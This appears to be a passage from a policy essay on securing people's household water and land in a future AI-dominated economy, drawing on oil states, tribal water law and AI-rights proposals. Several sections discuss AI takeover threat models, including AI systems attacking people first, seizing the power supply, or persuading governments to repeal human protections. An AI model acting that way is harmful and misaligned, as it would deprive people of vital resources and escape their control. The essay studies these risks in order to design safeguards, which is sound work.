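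Government payments could weaken people further by making them dependent on the state, whereas a state that relies on its citizens' taxes needs their cooperation. Duvenaud expects many unemployed people to become full-time activists, because the only way to get ahead would be to persuade the government to pay their group more. Governments might then try to limit the public's power so that they could govern in peace.

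The historical part of this argument is plausible, though it is hard to separate a government's need for its people from other causes of reform, such as religion or war. The claim that AI will remove that need is a forecast. According to *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), corporate taxes provided only 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. A large rise in that share, with a fall in taxes on work, would be an early sign that governments were starting to depend on AI companies instead of their people.

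### States that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money without taxing their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most depend on oil. Drago and Laine draw on Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of two such states, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both earned a little over 8,000 dollars per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

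Oman shows that a government may spend generously on people whose taxes it does not need. But Eibl and Hertog think oil-rich rulers do this when they fear a rebellion that could win public support, and Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970 during such a rebellion. If fear of revolt explains the spending, Oman is a less reassuring example, because an automated army could remove that fear.

Norway is more encouraging. It gets about 30% of state revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per person in a national fund. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is a good reason to adopt priority rules early, while governments still depend on people.

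However, Norway still needs people to staff its hospitals and oil platforms, and still taxes their wages. No oil state has been able to do without human work altogether. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, both for this reason and because oil eventually runs out, which gives a government some incentive to educate its people for other work.

### Taxing people off their land

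Duvenaud predicts that society may come to see an acre of comfortable people as "criminally decadent", which is a claim about public opinion as well as money. In his scenario, AI systems are more charming and persuasive than people, and their supporters call it prejudice to reserve resources for one species. Arguing for such a reserve might become illegal. A priority rule would be an obvious target because it openly gives people something that others would pay more for.

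AI interests might not need to repeal the rule that forbids selling a family's land to an AI operator. People on internet forums have pointed out that a land tax could force families out while the rule stayed in place. Suppose an operator would pay 100,000 dollars a year to rent the land under a family's house, and the state taxes land at 80% of its rental value. The family owes 80,000 dollars a year. If its income is 40,000 dollars, it will lose the house. Many Native American families lost their plots through unpaid taxes in a similar way.

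One reply is that the family could own shares, which might grow in value as fast as the tax does. Another is that rich AI owners might oppose the tax because a richer group could later use it against them. If nobody knows who will be richest next, everyone has some reason to keep property secure, even for owners who produce nothing.

The objectors compare AI systems to young people today, who could vote to seize the property of the retired but do not, because they expect to grow old, love their parents, and would find it hard to organise. Of these restraints, only the difficulty of organising would clearly apply to AI systems, and they might be much better at it than people are. Both sides are guessing about how AI systems would behave. A government could reduce the risk now by exempting basic household land and water from tax, although a later government could end the exemption.

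### Tribal water after 1908

The tribes of the American West had strong water rights but very little economic or political weight, so their history is the best test in water law of whether a state honours the claims of people it has little need for.

The Supreme Court recognised Native American tribes' reserved water rights in *Winters* in 1908, but most tribes gained little from them for more than half a century. Settlers and cities took the water first, often with the help of federal dams and canals. In 1973 the National Water Commission called the government's failure to protect tribal water "one of the sorrier chapters" in its treatment of tribes.

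The federal government was supposed to act as the tribes' trustee, but the Interior Department, which looked after tribal water, also built irrigation projects for other farmers. On Nevada's Truckee River, government lawyers represented both the Pyramid Lake tribe and a competing irrigation project in a case that ended in 1944. The government later tried to get the tribe more water, but in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the 1944 result was final.

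The tribes could do little about this through elections. Congress did not make all Native Americans citizens until 1924, and Arizona and New Mexico kept most of those on reservations from voting until 1948.

*Arizona v. California* was a chance to settle many tribal claims at once. A Justice Department lawyer warned in a 1953 memo that leaving tribes out of the case would harm them, according to Rural News Network's *States opposed tribes’ access to the Colorado River 70 years ago*. Norman Littell, a lawyer for the Navajo Nation, gave President Kennedy a similar warning in 1961. The states still kept most tribes' claims out, according to ProPublica's *History repeats itself with state opposition to tribal water rights* (2023), which draws on records found by the historian Christian McMillen.

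The five tribes whose claims the court did decide won 905,496 acre-feet a year, enough to irrigate 135,636 acres. At the time, they were irrigating fewer than 36,000. Chambers and Echohawk (1992), two lawyers who worked for tribes, give these figures in *Implementing the Winters Doctrine of Indian Reserved Water Rights*. They estimated that Native Americans irrigated 500,000 to 600,000 acres across the country, while other Americans irrigated about 46 million.

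The decision made the tribes harder to ignore. It implied that many other tribes had very large claims that outranked their neighbours' rights. Nobody knew exactly how large these claims were, so a farmer or city with a junior right could not tell how much water would be left. Several western states therefore went to court to get the amounts fixed. They preferred their own courts, but the tribes resisted because those courts were often hostile to them. The Supreme Court mostly sided with the states, but told state judges to follow federal law.

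These lawsuits could involve thousands of water users and cost millions of dollars. Wyoming began one in 1977, and the trials and appeals took twelve years. Settling was often more attractive, especially because Congress would help to pay. In a typical settlement, a tribe gives up part of its claim in return for a definite quantity of water, plus money for canals, storage or other development, and its neighbours can usually keep irrigating.

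Congress has approved more than 30 tribal water settlements since 1978. A 1982 settlement for the Tohono O'odham ended a lawsuit against 17,000 water claimants around Tucson and promised the tribe water from the Central Arizona Project. The Gila River Indian Community, whose farms had dried up in the nineteenth century as settlers diverted the river upstream, won 653,500 acre-feet of water a year in a 2004 settlement.

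For decades the tribes lacked money, votes and a reliable trustee, but they had agreements that courts treated as binding and rights that did not lapse through disuse. From the 1960s they also had more lawyers of their own. Their neighbours' uncertainty gave them bargaining power. None of these advantages depended on the government needing their labour or taxes, so the record is evidence against the claim that a state will always abandon people it does not need.

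The tribes' experience is weak evidence that households would be safe in an AI economy. The judges and legislators who eventually helped the tribes were human and answered to human voters. The tribes were also a small part of the population, so Congress could compensate them at little cost to each taxpayer. Even with these advantages, many tribes waited most of a century, and some are still waiting. The American Bar Association expects the 2023 ruling against the Navajo Nation to affect later tribal efforts to get water. Households need water immediately, so a right that survives decades of neglect might help their grandchildren but would not protect them.

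### Whether support for people who do not work would last

Trammell and Ho think the argument from need may be too fatalistic. Nearly every rich country makes large payments to people whose work employers do not value highly, including disabled people and especially the elderly. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would stop these payments from continuing indefinitely.

They explain how a group of rich taxpayers could keep the system going. If one of them cheats, the others' taxes pay for the courts that punish the cheat. Each keeps paying because stopping would bring the same punishment. The arrangement does not depend on whether the people who receive the money work.

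Such protection depends on continued support from those with power. The elderly are an imperfect comparison, because they vote, many paid taxes for decades, and younger taxpayers hope to be old one day. An AI operator would have no such reason to identify with a person who cannot work. Trammell and Ho themselves see why people might want a stronger guarantee than the continued cooperation of the wealthy.

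Cost would also matter, and support for people becomes easier to sustain only if the economy grows faster than the price of what they need. In the valley with 60,000 households, guaranteeing everyone's water at 20 dollars a cubic metre costs 144 million dollars a year. If the valley's economy produces 6 billion dollars a year, that is 2.4% of output. If the economy grows tenfold and the price of water stays the same, the share falls to 0.24%, which may seem too little to fight over. But if the price of water also rises tenfold, the share stays at 2.4%.

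### Giving AI systems a stake in the law

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AI systems a reason to preserve the legal order by letting them make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as companies can. The proposal covers AI systems that pursue long-term goals of their own and could resist their owners. Under present law, an owner can shut such a system down, so the system has reason to attack first, and people have reason to stop it before it does.

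They describe this as a game. If both sides leave each other alone, each gets 3,000 points. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither attacked than if both did.

Enforceable contracts make trade possible. In the example, each trade gives each side 3 points, and the two can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each has 5,001 points, more than it could have gained from a surprise attack. Peace then becomes the best choice, as long as each side expects the other to keep it.

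If this works, AI systems would have a reason to respect people's water rights too, since a government that could cancel those rights might cancel AI contracts next. There is some evidence that trade encourages peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

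Salib and Goldstein leave discounting, which means valuing later gains less than immediate ones, out of their game. They say that including it would generally mean more trades were needed, but more trades cannot always make up for impatience. As an illustration, if each trade were worth 0.1% less to both sides than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000 points, and attacking would be worth more.

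Peace could also leave people with very little. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war between people and AI systems that would destroy 20% of all resources. If each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each would expect to end up with 40%, so both would prefer a deal that gave them more. If the AI systems had a 90% chance of winning, they would expect 72% and people only 8%. Both sides would still do better with a deal that left people with 10% than by going to war.

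Salib and Goldstein accept that their approach fails if AI systems become powerful enough to win a conflict with people while losing almost nothing, or if people have nothing left to trade. Energy is as hard a case here as it was for wages, because if it is the main limit on AI, an AI system would have an incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark." Their argument is therefore weakest where AI systems and people need the same scarce resource, which is where people most need priority.

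Even AI systems that never break the law could leave people without water by buying it all. In Korinek's model, people receive all the rents if machines cannot own property, and property rights for AI would remove that protection. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a short version of a companion paper by Salib and Goldstein, argues that growth could still make up for what AI systems consume. If AI systems use half of all resources but the economy becomes more than twice as large as it would otherwise be, people can still be better off.

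That reasoning works only for things an economy can make more of. The valley has a fixed supply of a million cubic metres of water a month, and its households need 600,000. If AI systems take half, the households will be 100,000 cubic metres short each month, however large the economy becomes.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose an "A-corp", a company that AI systems run but identifiable people own. They respond to the worry about gradual disempowerment by noting that governments could tax A-corps and share out the money, and that voters could ban A-corps from critical sectors. This plan is reasonable as long as governments still respond to voters, but if the argument from need is right, governments will stop doing so.

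A compromise is to let AI systems own money, computers and most other property, but not the water and land that people need to live. The AI systems would still have plenty to lose if the legal system collapsed. Salib and Goldstein already would not let AI systems copy themselves freely, and they suggest that an AI system could lose its property rights if it used its wealth to become more dangerous to people. A ban on buying household water would be a much smaller restriction than either of these.

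### Repeal and evasion

A rule that protects household water may fail because operators get around it or because it is repealed after the next election. Securing the supply therefore requires different measures against evasion and repeal.

Putting the rule in a constitution mainly protects it from repeal. In 2016 Slovenia amended its constitution to give priority to drinking water and household supply, and to keep that water from being treated as a commodity. An ordinary majority in parliament cannot undo this. Amending the US Constitution requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

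The exact wording of a protection matters. Alaska's constitution protects the money in the state's oil fund, but an ordinary law governs the yearly dividend to residents. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's highest court upheld the cut, though the fund itself stayed intact. A constitution that protected the valley's reserve but not its delivery to households could fail in the same way.

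Judges can also change what a constitution means in practice, as Colorado's judges did when they made cities pay for water taken under the household preference. AI could make reinterpretation more common. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to take a growing part in writing, interpreting and enforcing law, including law that applies to them. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a ChatGPT-drafted ordinance about water meters.

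Kolt also warns that many of these agents may run on the same few models. If one of those models were biased against household claims, that bias could affect the legislature, the water agency and the courts, which are supposed to check one another. Writing a fixed amount into the rule would help, because "10 cubic metres a month" leaves less to interpret than "sufficient water".

Spreading ownership widely gives more people a reason to resist repeal. But it can make evasion easier, because an operator can buy from owners one at a time, as cities did in Crowley County. A ban on selling the basic household quantity would prevent that. A public register of A-corps and their owners would make it harder for an operator to hide its purchases behind many companies.

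People may be able to protect a supply by controlling the equipment. If a town owns its pumps and the switches that power a data centre, the data centre's operator needs the town's cooperation as well as a favourable law. But Trammell and Ho warn that badly designed "kill switches" would be extremely dangerous when the machines are critical infrastructure.

In November 1924, Owens Valley residents seized gates on the Los Angeles aqueduct and sent the water back into their valley for four days. The protest attracted wide attention, but Los Angeles got its aqueduct back and went on buying land. Physical control gives people bargaining power only while they can hold the equipment, and automated police could make it harder to hold.

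| Measure | Does it make repeal harder? | Does it make evasion harder? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the quantity in a constitution | Yes | A little, if the wording is precise |
| Spread claims among many people | Yes, because more people would lose | No, unless the law also limits sales |
| Ban sale of the basic quantity and exempt it from tax | No | Yes |
| Register the owners of AI-run companies | No | Yes |
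| Give towns control of pumps and switches | Somewhat, because a repeal is harder to carry out | Yes, while they can hold the equipment |

The claim that a state will abandon people once it no longer needs them is conjecture, since no state has ever been in that position. But waiting for proof would be risky, because amending a constitution or buying a town's pumps takes votes and money, and people have more of both now than they would if the forecast came true.
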